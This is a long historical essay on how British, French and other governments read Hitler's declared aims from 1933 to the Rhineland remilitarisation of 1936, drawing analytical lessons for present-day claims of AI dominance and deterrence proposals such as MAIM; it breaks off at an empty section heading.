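# Dismissed declarations of aggressive aims in the 1930s and what they teach about claims to AI supremacy

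## The argument that stated ambitions should be believed

In the 1920s Adolf Hitler published a programme of territorial expansion for Germany. He took power in January 1933, rearmed the country and seized land on its borders, while Britain and France, the powers best placed to stop him, protested or made concessions. In September 1939 he invaded Poland, starting the Second World War in Europe. Politicians have since drawn the general rule that a leader who announces aggressive aims probably means them, and that other states should resist early, while they can still do so with few losses.

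The rule could now be used in arguments about artificial intelligence, because governments and companies declare that they intend to lead, win or dominate in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" the day after attending his inauguration in January 2025. Some strategists expect rivals to answer such ambitions with a deterrent threat, warning that a stated harm will follow if a rival takes a stated step. The best-known proposal is MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field that matters). IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the proposal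 claim by claim.

Others regard talk of AI dominance as bluster, and a threat of sabotage as a wild response to a slogan. Colin Kahl, in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in the technology. Alvin Wang Graylin, the guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, rejects the idea that China will win if America slows down. Transformer adds that the companies telling the story of a race have a motive, because the story serves them. Not all of these objections bear on whether the stated ambitions are sincere. A state can sincerely pursue an unattainable aim and do enormous damage on the way, as Hitler did. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* makes the opposite complaint about the companies. It says their founders have warned for years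 that their product could replace people or worse, and now seem baffled when the public believes them.

The 1930s are the standard reply to anyone who calls a declaration bluster. President George W. Bush gave an unusually clear version of that reply in a speech on terrorism on 5 September 2006. "The world ignored Hitler's words, and paid a terrible price," he told an audience of military officers, according to The White House's *President Discusses Global War on Terror* (2006). He made the same point about Lenin, then argued that Osama bin Laden had stated his intentions just as clearly, and went on to apply the reasoning to Iran. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

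1. Hitler announced his aims in advance.
2. The governments that could have stopped him dismissed what he had announced.
3. Their dismissal caused the disaster, in the sense that earlier resistance would have prevented it or made it much smaller.
4. Declared aims of this kind should therefore trigger resistance now.

Each premise needs a different test. Whether Hitler announced his aims depends on what he wrote and how closely he followed it. In a passage reprinted in Derechos' *Defining International Aggression*, the Nuremberg tribunal found the importance of *Mein Kampf* in the "unmistakable attitude of aggression" throughout, and treated the book as neither a literary exercise nor an inflexible plan. That supports a weaker premise than the one politicians usually state, since an attitude does not specify what he would do or when. Testing whether governments dismissed the announcement requires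 cabinet papers and diplomatic reports. The causal premise is harder to test, because it concerns a war that Britain and France might have fought, or avoided, in 1936 or 1938.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the present speaker resembles Hitler in the ways that mattered, which one case cannot establish. People remember Hitler's declarations because he acted on them, but few remember belligerent manifestos whose authors did nothing. Any estimate of how often such declarations come true has to include those manifestos as well.

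### What it means to dismiss a declaration

"Dismissed" covers three different failures, and the argument changes according to which of them occurred.

A government may not have known of a declaration, and in that case it cannot have discounted it. *Nazi Foreign Policy*, by the historian Richard J. Evans, reports that on 3 February 1933, four days after taking office, Hitler privately told senior army officers that he would invade eastern Europe once rearmament was complete and expel scores of millions of its Slav inhabitants.

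A government may know of the declaration and not believe it. For example, a diplomat might have read *Mein Kampf* and attributed its plans to the bitterness of a failed rebel. People may doubt that a speaker means what he says or that he can do it, a distinction Bush touched on when he spoke of Americans who hope that terrorists "will not, or cannot, do what they say". The first doubt calls for evidence about intentions, and the second for evidence about armies and money.

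A government may also believe the declaration but decide not to act on it yet. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) attributes this position to British leaders. On this account, they understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. By the Rhineland crisis of 1936, they believed the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. They made concessions to delay the fight until then.

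Historians disagree about how far that account is right, but to the extent that it is, it weakens the argument considerably. The advice to "believe what he says" is meant for people who doubt him. It does nothing for a cabinet that already believes him but lacks an army, and very little for one that has never seen the relevant document.

### Two ways of being wrong

A government judging a declared aim can make two errors. It can discount a real aim, which is a missed threat, as when a minister in 1936 believed the Rhineland was Hitler's last grievance. It can also raise a false alarm by acting against an aim that is absent, exaggerated or harmless. An example would be a state sabotaging a foreign laboratory over a boast its director made to attract investors.

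With the same evidence, a government can usually miss fewer threats only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Let *p* be the probability that the declared aim is real, *M* the harm from a missed threat and *F* the harm from a false alarm. If resistance works, and does little harm when the danger is genuine, doing nothing has an expected harm of *p* × *M* and resisting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Resisting is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed threat would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, any probability above 10 per cent justifies resisting. If the two errors would do equal harm, the probability has to exceed 50 per cent.

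People who appeal to the 1930s tend to set *M* equal to the harm of a world war and say little about *F*. That omission matters when the proposed resistance is an attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres, because acting on a false alarm could also be catastrophic. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that resistance works, which may well be false.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. The Daily Economy's *It Is Not 1938* accuses Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, of this for comparing a recent Munich Security Conference to September 1938. Kempe was using the Munich analogy, the argument that a present rival resembles Hitler in 1938, so concessions will bring a worse war later. The Diplomat's *The Munich Agreement* (2024) draws three lessons from Munich for the Taiwan Strait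 but concedes that such parallels are often overdone. A bad analogy can also understate a danger. After commentators called President Trump's policy towards Vladimir Putin a new appeasement, the historian Phillips O'Brien (2026) objected in *No This Is Not Yalta Mark II Nor Appeasement Mark II* that the comparison makes present conduct look more benign than it is.

A country can also be a threat without declaring aggressive aims. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, warns against projecting ideological aggression onto the Chinese Communist Party without evidence, but also gives a counterargument. A European in 1895 who dismissed American industrialisation because the United States had almost no army would have been mistaken. On this view, rich and powerful countries tend to become aggressive however passive they seemed before, and their statements are irrelevant.

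### Cheap talk, costly signals and the size of an aim

Scholars of international relations have a more general reason for doubting declarations. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) sets out the reasoning. If an action requires no sacrifice, states with good or bad intentions could take it, so an observer learns nothing from it. Statements of this sort are called cheap talk. On 21 May 1935 the German government announced that it would respect the territorial terms of the peace settlement. On the same day it passed a secret law defining the powers of ministers in the event of war, as the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg found in its 1946 judgment.

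A costly signal is an action so expensive or binding that a speaker with different aims would be unlikely to take it. Yarhi-Milo counts an action as costly if it uses up significant resources that the state cannot recover, or if it severely limits what the state can do later. Germany's return to conscription in March 1935, for an army of 500,000 men, was costly in this sense, but it was also ambiguous, because a state would need a large army whether it wanted conquest or parity with France.

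Cheap talk theory applies mainly to what a speaker tells an opponent. Bush's speech relied partly on captured documents that, in his words, the terrorists "never meant for us to see". A private plan is better evidence than a public boast because its author had less reason to posture. Arguments for believing public declarations often use private documents like these as support.

The size of the aim matters as much as its sincerity. A state with limited aims would stop after winning particular changes, as Germany would have done if it had wanted only to regain full military control of its own Rhineland. A state with unlimited aims wants to keep expanding, as Germany did when it sought to conquer living space in Russia. Until March 1939, observers could read Hitler's territorial moves either way, since each concerned German soil or a largely German-speaking population.

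Appeasement means making concessions to a rival to remove its grievances, avoid war or gain time. The case for it depends on whether the rival's aims are limited. Concessions can satisfy a rival with limited aims, but one with unlimited aims will take them and ask for more. The famous example is Britain's acceptance of Germany's claim to part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, which gave the word its bad name. The older sense was neutral. The historian Paul Kennedy, whom Treisman (2004) cites, defined appeasement as settling quarrels by admitting and satisfying grievances, and saw it as a consistent part of British foreign policy from 1865 to 1939. Treisman argues that for states in decline, such policies often seem to work better than fighting to demonstrate resolve.

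### The settlement that Hitler overturned

Germany's grievances began with the Treaty of Versailles, signed on 28 June 1919 after its defeat in the First World War. The treaty's clauses, reproduced in Fordham University's Internet Modern History Sourcebook, limited the German army to 100,000 men, including officers, and allowed it only to keep order and control the frontiers. Germany lost Alsace-Lorraine to France and gave up its overseas colonies. The League of Nations, a new international body for preventing war, took over the government of the Saar, a coal-mining region, for fifteen years, after which the inhabitants would vote on their future. Germany also had to accept responsibility for the damage of the war and pay reparations. Britain and France agreed at Lausanne in 1932 to suspend the payments, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Prewar Expansion* notes. By the time Hitler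 took office, the burden of reparations had therefore largely gone, and revising Versailles was already an ordinary part of diplomacy.

The treaty also created a demilitarised zone in the Rhineland, the part of Germany nearest to France and Belgium. *Articles 42-44 of the Versailles Treaty* (Nuremberg Trials Project, 1919) barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres of its eastern bank. Any violation would count as "a hostile act" against the signatories.

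Germany had the Versailles terms forced on it, but it helped to write the Locarno treaties of 1925. Its foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, proposed a mutual guarantee of the Franco-German frontier and the demilitarised zone, and the final version also covered the Belgian frontier. Britain and Italy were the guarantors. Article 4 of the *Treaty of Mutual Guarantee between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* (Nuremberg Trials Project, 1925) set out two procedures. Normally, a country that alleged a breach would take it to the Council of the League, and the guarantors would assist once the Council had confirmed it. In a flagrant case, the guarantors had to help as soon as they were themselves satisfied that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that troops gathering in the zone, or a similar emergency, made immediate action necessary. A guarantor that did not want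 to fight could therefore say that the case was not flagrant.

British government historians, in *What's the context?* (2015), point to two further weaknesses. Germany did not guarantee its eastern frontiers, so Poland and Czechoslovakia had only French promises of assistance. And Britain could do little to enforce its own guarantee, since its army was scattered across the empire and the force available for the continent was too small for modern warfare.

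Evans, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and the International Military Tribunal between them date most of the events that followed.

| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1933 | Hitler becomes Chancellor | Yes |
| 3 February 1933 | Hitler tells senior officers that he will invade eastern Europe | No |
| 14 October 1933 | Germany leaves the disarmament talks and the League of Nations | Yes |
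| January 1934 | Germany and Poland sign a ten-year non-aggression pact | Yes |
| 10–16 March 1935 | Germany announces an air force, then conscription | Yes |
| 21 May 1935 | Germany promises to respect Locarno and passes a secret defence law | The promise only |
| 18 June 1935 | Britain agrees to a German navy 35 per cent the size of its own | Yes |
| 7 March 1936 | German troops enter the demilitarised Rhineland | Yes |
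| 5 November 1937 | Hitler tells his military chiefs that he intends to conquer Austria and Czechoslovakia | No |
| 12 March 1938 | German troops enter Austria, which Germany annexes the next day | Yes |
| 28–30 May 1938 | Hitler tells generals and officials of his decision to smash Czechoslovakia | No |
| 29–30 September 1938 | At Munich, Britain, France and Italy agree to Germany's annexation of the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking border area of Czechoslovakia | Yes |
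| 15 March 1939 | Germany occupies the Czech lands | Yes |
| 23 March 1939 | Germany takes Memel from Lithuania | Yes |
| Spring 1939 | Britain and France guarantee Poland against German attack | Yes |
| 23 August 1939 | Germany and the Soviet Union sign a pact, with a secret protocol dividing eastern Europe | The pact only |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland | Yes |

After January 1933 Hitler kept his plainest statements of conquest for generals and officials. In public he threatened war over the Sudetenland, but he also promised to respect the western frontiers, signed a pact with Poland and pledged peace at Munich. A foreign government that wanted to take him at his word therefore had to choose between his book from the mid-1920s and the more recent, more official assurances he gave as head of government.

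## Mein Kampf and its readers, 1925 to 1936

Hitler began *Mein Kampf* ("My Struggle") in 1924, in a Bavarian prison, while serving a sentence for a failed coup in Munich. Gallo and Patin (2020), in *»Mein Kampf« en France*, describe how a planned defence statement grew into a larger project, meant to restore his authority over the Nazi party and establish him as a political thinker. The first volume, largely autobiography, came out in 1925. He wrote and dictated the second, a more theoretical account of his worldview, in 1925 and 1926, after his release. Most of the foreign policy passages that later alarmed diplomats are in the second volume, which became important when he tried to explain them away.

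### What Hitler wrote about foreign policy

Hitler's argument starts from the crude biological claim that peoples, like animals, survive by fighting, and that a growing people needs land to feed itself. He dismissed the ordinary nationalist demand to restore the frontiers of 1914 as absurd because, he argued, they had neither enclosed all Germans nor given them enough land. He also rejected the overseas colonies and naval rivalry of the Kaiser's time. He wanted Germany to take land in Europe instead, chiefly from Russia and the smaller states on its border. He called France the mortal enemy, expected it to oppose any strong Germany, and wanted to defeat it so that Germany could expand in the east.

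He needed allies for this, and he thought only Britain and Italy would do. He believed both would welcome a counterweight to France. In return for their friendship, he was ready to accept British sea power and let Italy keep the German-speaking South Tyrol. He ruled out an alliance with Russia, and he wanted Germany to take on its enemies one at a time.

These aims were unlimited. No revision of Versailles could have satisfied them, because Hitler thought Germany's borders before Versailles were also too small.

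Hitler gave no dates or order of campaigns in Mein Kampf, and he wrote little about Poland, which lay between Germany and the land he wanted. Gallo and Patin call the book a would-be programme that was never concrete enough to supply a list of actions. A British ambassador who studied it took from it the idea that a hundred years was nothing in the life of a nation. A government that believed every word could therefore still not have known whether to prepare for war in three years or thirty.

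### What foreigners could read

The first English edition of *Mein Kampf*, published in London by Hurst & Blackett in 1933, contained less than half of the original, and the cuts fell especially on foreign policy. Stone found in *The 'Mein Kampf Ramp'* (2008) that the translator, E. T. S. Dugdale, had offered the firm an existing translation, and that Hitler's German publisher, Eher Verlag, had then insisted on further cuts. The Duchess of Atholl, a British politician who wrote the preface to a 1936 pamphlet of the missing passages, said that nobody who read the English edition could have any idea of the policy in the original. That was a little unfair, because James and Patience Barnes, whose history of the book's publication Stone cites, found that the edition still included foreign expansion and the repudiation of Versailles.

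In France, Fernand Sorlot, a far-right publisher drawn to Italian fascism, issued a full translation of *Mein Kampf* without permission in February 1934. Lefranc (2020), in *Interdire »Mein Kampf« aux Français*, recounts that the International League against Anti-Semitism secretly helped to pay for it by buying 5,000 copies in advance. The league kept about a thousand for its members and meant to use the rest for lobbying. Hitler had the German publisher Eher Verlag sue for copyright infringement, so a political quarrel reached the court as a commercial dispute between two publishers. According to Lefranc, a Paris commercial court ruled for Eher on 18 June 1934, ordered Sorlot to stop publication and had the stock destroyed. Sorlot evaded the ban until 1940, and other publishers put out more than forty partial editions.

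Gallo and Patin think Hitler sued because he feared that his tirades against France would undermine the peace offensive of his first years in office. The lawsuit alone was ambiguous, since an author who had changed his mind might also want an old book withdrawn. But Hitler did not withdraw the book in Germany, where it sold millions of copies. This fits a desire to keep the text from foreigners much better than it fits a change of mind.

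Emily Lorimer, who had taught German philology at Oxford and edited a newspaper in Basra, spent years trying to get the whole of *Mein Kampf* to British readers. In October 1932, before she had read the book, she heard Hitler speak in Cologne and sent her mother a postcard about the "splendid show". By November 1933 she was complaining in print about the cuts in the English edition. She published her own summary, *What Hitler Wants*, as a sixpenny Penguin in January 1939. Sir Henry Strakosch, a financier, told her that he was sending some 2,400 copies to members of parliament in Britain, the dominions, India and the United States. The reviewer in The Times accepted that she had summarised the Nazi ideologist Alfred Rosenberg tolerably well, but wondered whether such nonsense was worth worrying about.

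Hurst & Blackett published a full English text, translated by James Murphy, in March 1939, and two American publishers issued rival versions that spring. Lorimer checked Murphy's translation phrase by phrase against the German. She conceded that it was literally accurate but complained that it had lost the violence of the original. When she learned that Murphy had worked for Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry, she concluded that he was a Nazi, but the Barneses' research does not support this. She also overstated her main case by claiming that *Mein Kampf* had foreshadowed everything Hitler had done. Seven months after her own book appeared, he signed a pact with Stalin that *Mein Kampf* had not foreshadowed.

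The missing translations explain much of the British public's ignorance, but much less of the Cabinet's. Lorimer wrote that apparently no minister could read the book in German, but their ambassador in Berlin had summarised it for them within three months of Hitler's taking office.

### Rumbold's forecast

Sir Horace Rumbold sent his summary of *Mein Kampf* to the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, on 26 April 1933. It is the first of the embassy reports collected in the British Cabinet's *The German Danger* (1936). Rumbold gave page references to the German edition and set out Hitler's argument about struggle, his search for allies, his plan to single out enemies one at a time, and his aim of expanding towards Russia and the Baltic states. He then asked how much of it still applied.

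Rumbold's first reason for taking the book seriously was that Hitler's prospects of power in 1925 were so remote that he could write candidly. Rumbold guessed that by 1933 Hitler would have been glad to suppress every copy. On this view the book, though public, had some of the value of a private document.

Rumbold also compared the book with what the new government was doing. Hitler had called the main points of his programme granite pillars, and the campaign against the Jews suggested to Rumbold that Hitler would give way only to energetic opposition, even on lesser points. The embassy's military attaché had described a training system that would start at age twelve and build up a large reserve outside the regular army. Konstantin Hierl, a newly appointed state secretary, had argued in a 1929 pamphlet that resisting the Allies would eventually mean war. Rumbold inferred that Germany was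 trying to reach a point from which it could attack before its opponents could interfere.

Rumbold wrote that it was uncertain how far Hitler would put his "fantastic proposals" into operation, and allowed that Germans might turn against the new spirit. The Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Rumbold Dispatch* fairly presents the document as a warning not to believe that Hitler had moderated his views, but it omits these reservations and how little Rumbold asked for. He wrote that Germany's neighbours had reason to be vigilant and might have to decide on their attitude sooner than they had planned. He did not propose an alliance, a level of armaments or a German action that Britain should refuse to accept.

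Rumbold's one prediction that his readers could soon check was that Hitler's government would repeat its protestations of peace from time to time, to "lull the outer world into a sense of security". Hitler made another such protestation three weeks later.

### The peaceful declarations

On 17 May 1933 Hitler told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that Germany wanted peace and would disband its armed forces if its neighbours disbanded theirs. He also said he had no wish to turn other peoples into Germans. Even the Social Democrats who were still in the chamber voted for his declaration. According to *Hitlers Werben um England 1933 bis 1936*, a German history of his courtship of Britain, he feared a French attack while Germany was weak and saw that its neighbours' strongest feeling was a deep love of peace. He and his propagandists repeated the message for months, until the horror that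 had greeted his takeover faded into distrust, which no government acted on.

A reader with the German text of *Mein Kampf* could have noticed that the disclaimer about other peoples was consistent with the book. Hitler had written that only soil could be Germanised, never people. He objected to absorbing Slavs but did not suggest that he would leave them their land.

The speech committed Hitler to nothing, and it fitted Rumbold's prediction. Only Hitler's actions could count against Rumbold's suspicion, and in January 1934 he made a non-aggression pact with Poland, which looked like real evidence of moderation.

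The ten-year non-aggression pact with Poland, signed on 26 January, was very unpopular in Germany, which had lost territory to the new Polish state in 1919. Sir Eric Phipps, who had succeeded Rumbold in Berlin, reported on 31 January that the Reichstag had received the pact coldly. General Werner von Blomberg, the defence minister, had told him that none of Hitler's predecessors since the war would have dared to make such an agreement. Phipps took the pact as proof that Hitler was a statesman who could sacrifice some popularity for foreign policy. He guessed that Germany would not deliberately provoke an armed conflict for at least a decade.

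Phipps was in effect treating the pact as a costly signal. He was right that it required a sacrifice, but he misjudged which kind of leader would refuse to make it. A nationalist who wanted only the lost provinces back would have found the pact very hard to sign, but a leader who wanted Russian land could give up those provinces for the time being and hope for Polish help. *Hitlers Werben um England 1933 bis 1936* gives this as Hitler's reason, and adds that by 1935 at the latest he was offering Polish leaders a share in Ukraine. The pact therefore ruled out the limited aims that most observers attributed to him, but not unlimited ones.

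The Soviet government read it that way, and its officials repeatedly referred German diplomats to the chapters on living space. The foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, told them on 9 January 1934, while Germany and Poland were still negotiating, that he saw no sign that Hitler had given up the book's ideas, since new editions were still coming out in huge numbers. Soviet diplomats had also protested in June 1933, when Alfred Hugenberg, the economics minister, gave the press the text of a speech demanding African colonies and new land for German settlers. Hitler forced Hugenberg out within two weeks. The German history suggests that he did so because he disliked the demand for colonies, which would annoy Britain, and wanted to be rid of a rival party leader, but an observer could have taken the dismissal as a repudiation of the idea of expansion.

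Some German officials did not take the book seriously either. Bernhard von Bülow, the senior official at the German foreign ministry, wrote to his ambassador in Moscow on 6 February 1933 that Moscow was overestimating the change of government. He argued that the National Socialists would naturally be different people in office and would follow a different policy from the one they had proclaimed, as had always happened with every party. This was a reasonable generalisation from experience, but it was wrong in this case.

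### Readers who wavered

Phipps had thought about the problem harder than his verdict on the Polish pact suggests. In November 1933 he doubted whether Hitler himself knew how far he still held to *Mein Kampf*. Hitler had not changed his views on the Jews or Austria, but Phipps thought it too simple, and perhaps even dangerous, to assume that he stood by everything else he had written in prison. Phipps argued that "We cannot regard Hitler solely as the author of Mein Kampf", because Britain would then logically have to adopt preventive war. He proposed instead to bind Hitler with an agreement that Hitler had signed freely.

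The step about preventive war is weak, because a belief's terrible implications are not evidence against it, and preventive war was not the only policy that followed. Two months later Phipps himself suggested another. He wrote that Germany was still conscious enough of its weakness for a united front abroad to bring it to a halt, though the time was not far off when even a threat of force would fail. The same despatch also contains his forecast of perhaps ten quiet years, so a minister could have quoted it in support of either waiting or confronting Germany.

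The French ambassador, André François-Poncet, also wavered. In June 1933 he sent Paris a study of Hitler's ideology that a colleague had written. Schäfer (2020), in *»Mein Kampf« chez les Français d'Allemagne*, thinks it unlikely that François-Poncet read all of *Mein Kampf* while he was in Berlin. He turned to the book in crises. When Germany restored conscription in March 1935, he saw a programme being fulfilled step by step, and hoped that German garrisons would not appear just as suddenly in the Rhineland. In the summer of 1936 he wrote that he would believe Hitler had really changed his mind when he saw him stop persecuting the Jews. Six months later, though the persecution had not stopped, he reported that Hitler's tone on colonies showed how far Hitler had evolved since writing the book.

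After the war François-Poncet told the French public that everyone had read *Mein Kampf*. Schäfer treats this claim as self-justification, which is a good reason to rely on despatches from the 1930s rather than on memoirs. Uncertainty about whether the book still described Hitler's aims was common. Charles Appuhn, who edited French extracts from it in 1933, expected the experience of power to moderate Hitler's ambitions. Gallo and Patin describe a whole public that consulted the book like an oracle to find out whether he was still the man he had been in 1925.

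Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office in London, did not waver in his warnings about Germany. In April 1934 he sent ministers a memorandum on Germany's future that urged them to "listen to the Germans themselves", meaning that they should prefer what Nazis told their own people to what they told foreigners. He later told Lorimer that he had read *Mein Kampf* only in German, "a dreadful job". His warnings were weaker evidence than their accuracy might suggest, because he expected the worst of Germany in any case. Spartacus Educational's *Robert Vansittart* attributes to him a doctrine of "original German sin" in international relations. Colleagues who knew his views could not easily tell whether he was reacting to Hitler in particular.

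Vansittart sat on a committee that in February 1934 named Germany as the ultimate potential enemy and recommended a programme to repair Britain's defences. The Cabinet accepted this description of Germany, but in July it roughly halved the money proposed for the army, which would have to fight on the continent, and put more into aircraft for home defence.

### "The German Danger"

On 17 January 1936 Anthony Eden, who had become foreign secretary a few weeks earlier, circulated 32 reports from the Berlin embassy to the Cabinet, with Rumbold's despatch first. Ministers had already received most of them, but Eden thought they would have more effect as a series. In his covering note he concluded that German policy had developed steadily along "definite and pre-ordained lines" since 1933, and that Hitler meant to destroy the peace settlement and make Germany the dominant power in Europe, partly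 by territorial expansion. Eden considered only the form and direction of that expansion doubtful.

Eden recommended that Britain speed up and complete its rearmament, and that it consider whether some honourable modus vivendi with Hitler was still possible, though he warned that this would not be easy to achieve. The government published a larger rearmament programme on 3 March, but officials had been planning it since the previous year, so Eden's paper deserves little of the credit.

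The paper is hard to reconcile with the premise that British leaders dismissed what Hitler had announced. Seven weeks before German troops entered the Rhineland, the Cabinet had a summary of *Mein Kampf*, three years of reports on German conduct and the foreign secretary's opinion that the two formed a pattern. Ministers may not all have read the collection or agreed with it. Eden did not mention the book in his note, and he treated the direction of German expansion as an open question, although Rumbold's summary included Hitler's answer. The public saw none of this because the paper was secret, and Eden, worried about leaks, asked his colleagues to take particular care of it.

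The following month, the public saw an interview with Hitler by Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French journalist. Jouvenel told him that Germans treated *Mein Kampf* as a sort of bible, yet he had never corrected its hostile words about France. Time's *Germany Let's Be Friends* reported Hitler's answer that he was a politician, not an author preparing a new edition. "I am rectifying those statements daily in my foreign policy", he said, adding that a Franco-German understanding would be the best correction. Papers Past's *Hitler's Appeal*, a newspaper report of 2 March 1936, adds that he excused the hostile words by saying he had written the book in prison while French troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. He said the two countries no longer had any reason for conflict.

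Hitler's excuse was partly false. He wrote the second volume, with its chapters on alliances and eastern policy, after he left prison, and French troops left the Ruhr in the summer of 1925. The excuse also did not explain the plan to take land from Russia, which had never depended on a quarrel with France. Hitler had an immediate motive for sounding friendly, because the French parliament was then ratifying a treaty of mutual assistance with the Soviet Union.

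French officials doubted Hitler's sincerity but did not want Germany to be able to say they had ignored an offer. Their government told François-Poncet to ask exactly what Germany was proposing. This was a sensible response to talk that committed Hitler to nothing, because specific terms would have bound him. The same newspaper report already carried predictions that German troops would march into the Rhineland.

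### Was the book a programme?

These readers were all trying to decide whether *Mein Kampf* was a plan, and historians kept arguing about this after the war. A 1961 essay in APuZ, a German periodical on politics and contemporary history, called it an outright programme that served Hitler as a guide ten years later. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor denied this the same year in *The Origins of the Second World War*.

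Taylor thought that the ideas in *Mein Kampf* were common talk in Austrian cafés and German beer halls, and that Hitler's dreams of eastern conquest did not guide his day-to-day decisions. In Taylor's account, Hitler wanted what earlier German governments had wanted, to free Germany from Versailles and make it the strongest power in Europe. He waited for opportunities and took what other governments offered him. Taylor argued that statesmen are too absorbed by events to follow a preconceived plan, and that historians create the systems afterwards. The German émigré Franz Neumann had expressed a related view in 1942, writing that Nazism had no political theory and that its leaders did not take their own ideological pronouncements seriously.

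Hugh Trevor-Roper, professor of history at Oxford, replied in the magazine *Encounter* in July 1961. He pointed out that Hitler had published his aims in the 1920s, repeated them to his associates and then tried to carry them out by invading Russia. In his view Taylor had explained away the evidence of these statements instead of answering it. Hitler could be an opportunist about means and still hold to one end. Trevor-Roper had argued for this consistency a year earlier from four sources: *Mein Kampf*, conversations that the former Nazi Hermann Rauschning claimed to have had with Hitler, the wartime table talk and a set of monologues from 1945. Historians now distrust Rauschning's conversations and have doubts about the monologues, so the case rests on less evidence than it did then.

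In 1958 the historian Gerhard Weinberg found, among German documents captured by the Americans, the typescript of a second book that Hitler had dictated in 1928 and never published. It deals almost entirely with foreign policy. Hitler again rejected the frontiers of 1914, demanded land in the east and wanted Britain and Italy as allies. He also looked further ahead to a contest with the United States. Because he still held the same aims in 1928, well after his imprisonment and the Ruhr occupation, Mein Kampf cannot be explained simply as a product of his bitterness over them.

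The Hossbach memorandum is harder to interpret. On 5 November 1937, Hitler told his military chiefs and foreign minister that he intended to conquer Austria and Czechoslovakia. Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, his military adjutant, wrote the memorandum from notes five days later. Hitler said that Germany needed space, could get it only by force, and had to act by 1943 to 1945 at the latest, before it lost its lead in armaments. He would act earlier if civil strife paralysed France or if France went to war with Italy, and he thought such a war might come as soon as 1938.

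Taylor argued that Hitler had staged the meeting for domestic reasons, to win support for more rearmament, and that most of what he said was daydreaming. He had a point about the details. Germany took Austria and Czechoslovakia without a French civil war or a war between France and Italy. Hitler did not discuss conquering Russia at the meeting, and he now described Britain, his preferred ally in *Mein Kampf*, as a hate-filled enemy. But the document gives much less support to Taylor's view of Hitler's intentions, because it records Hitler telling the men who would have to carry out his orders that he meant to start a war for territory. The war minister, the head of the army and the foreign minister raised objections, and all three had lost their posts by early February 1938.

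A comparison of the book with what Germany did gives a mixed result.

| Hitler's position in *Mein Kampf* | What Germany did |
|---|---|
| Unite Austria with Germany | Annexed Austria in March 1938 |
| Form an alliance with Italy | Signed a military alliance in May 1939 |
| Form an alliance with Britain | Signed a naval agreement in 1935, then fought Britain from September 1939 |
| Refuse any alliance with Russia | Signed a pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 |
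| Defeat France to free Germany's hands in the east | Defeated France in June 1940, after conquering Poland |
| Take land from Russia | Invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 |

Readers who used *Mein Kampf* to predict Germany's next move would often have been wrong. They would have expected an agreement with Britain rather than with Stalin, and they would have learned almost nothing about Czechoslovakia. But they could have correctly judged from it that Hitler would not stop once he had united the German-speaking peoples, and the case for concessions depended on his stopping there.

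In early 1936, nobody in London or Paris had the documents that historians now use to settle the matter. Hitler's second book was in a safe, and the Hossbach meeting was almost two years away. Hitler set deadlines for war only in secret papers written after Eden's note: a memorandum of August 1936, in which he demanded that the army and the economy be ready within four years, and then Hossbach's record. Eden could have learned the direction of German expansion from Rumbold's despatch, but no document available to him gave the date.

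## The Rhineland, March 1936

Soon after dawn on Saturday 7 March 1936, nineteen German infantry battalions, about 20,000 men, entered the demilitarised zone with a handful of aircraft. By late morning they had reached the Rhine, and three battalions crossed to the west bank, the side that bordered France and Belgium. Foreigners in Berlin struggled to establish how many troops were involved. The American journalist William Shirer wrote in his diary that German officials had announced 2,000 troops, then 9,500, while his own information was that about 50,000 had gone in.

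The march broke Articles 42 and 43 of the Versailles treaty as well as the Locarno treaty. Breaking Locarno did more damage to Hitler's credibility, because he had always said that Germany was not bound by terms forced on it but would honour what it had freely signed. He had promised to respect Locarno on those grounds in May 1935. His foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, had written an escape clause into the promise, under which Germany would keep the treaty as long as the other parties did.

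### The offers of 7 March

Germany now used Neurath's escape clause. That morning the German ambassador in London gave Anthony Eden a memorandum arguing that France's new treaty with the Soviet Union had destroyed Locarno, leaving Germany free to resume full sovereignty in the zone. Eden replied that the other signatories disagreed and that Germany could have gone to arbitration. Neurath and his deputy had considered arbitration but advised Hitler against it, because a ruling might have taken away their excuse.

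The second half of the memorandum contained the peace offers. Hansard (1936) has the summary that Eden gave the House of Commons two days later:

- a new demilitarised zone on both sides of Germany's frontiers with France and Belgium
- non-aggression pacts with both countries for 25 years, guaranteed by Britain and Italy and open to the Netherlands
- an air pact, which Eden had himself proposed to the ambassador the day before
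- non-aggression pacts with Germany's eastern neighbours, on the model of the one with Poland
- Germany's return to the League of Nations, with the expectation of later talks about colonies

Germany gave up nothing on the day it made these offers, and most of them were promises of the kind it had just broken. The one offer with immediate physical consequences was the demilitarized zone on both sides of the frontier. It would have mainly burdened France, whose new fortifications, the Maginot Line, stood close to the frontier.

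Members of Parliament quickly noticed the gaps in Hitler's offers. One asked whether they covered Austria, and Eden said that, as he understood it, they extended only to neighbours in the west and east. Another asked whether the eastern neighbours included Russia. "To that there is a geographical answer", Eden replied, meaning that Germany and the Soviet Union had no common border. Hitler had written in *Mein Kampf* that Germany should absorb Austria and take land from Russia, and his offers left out both countries.

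### An act that fitted two Germanies

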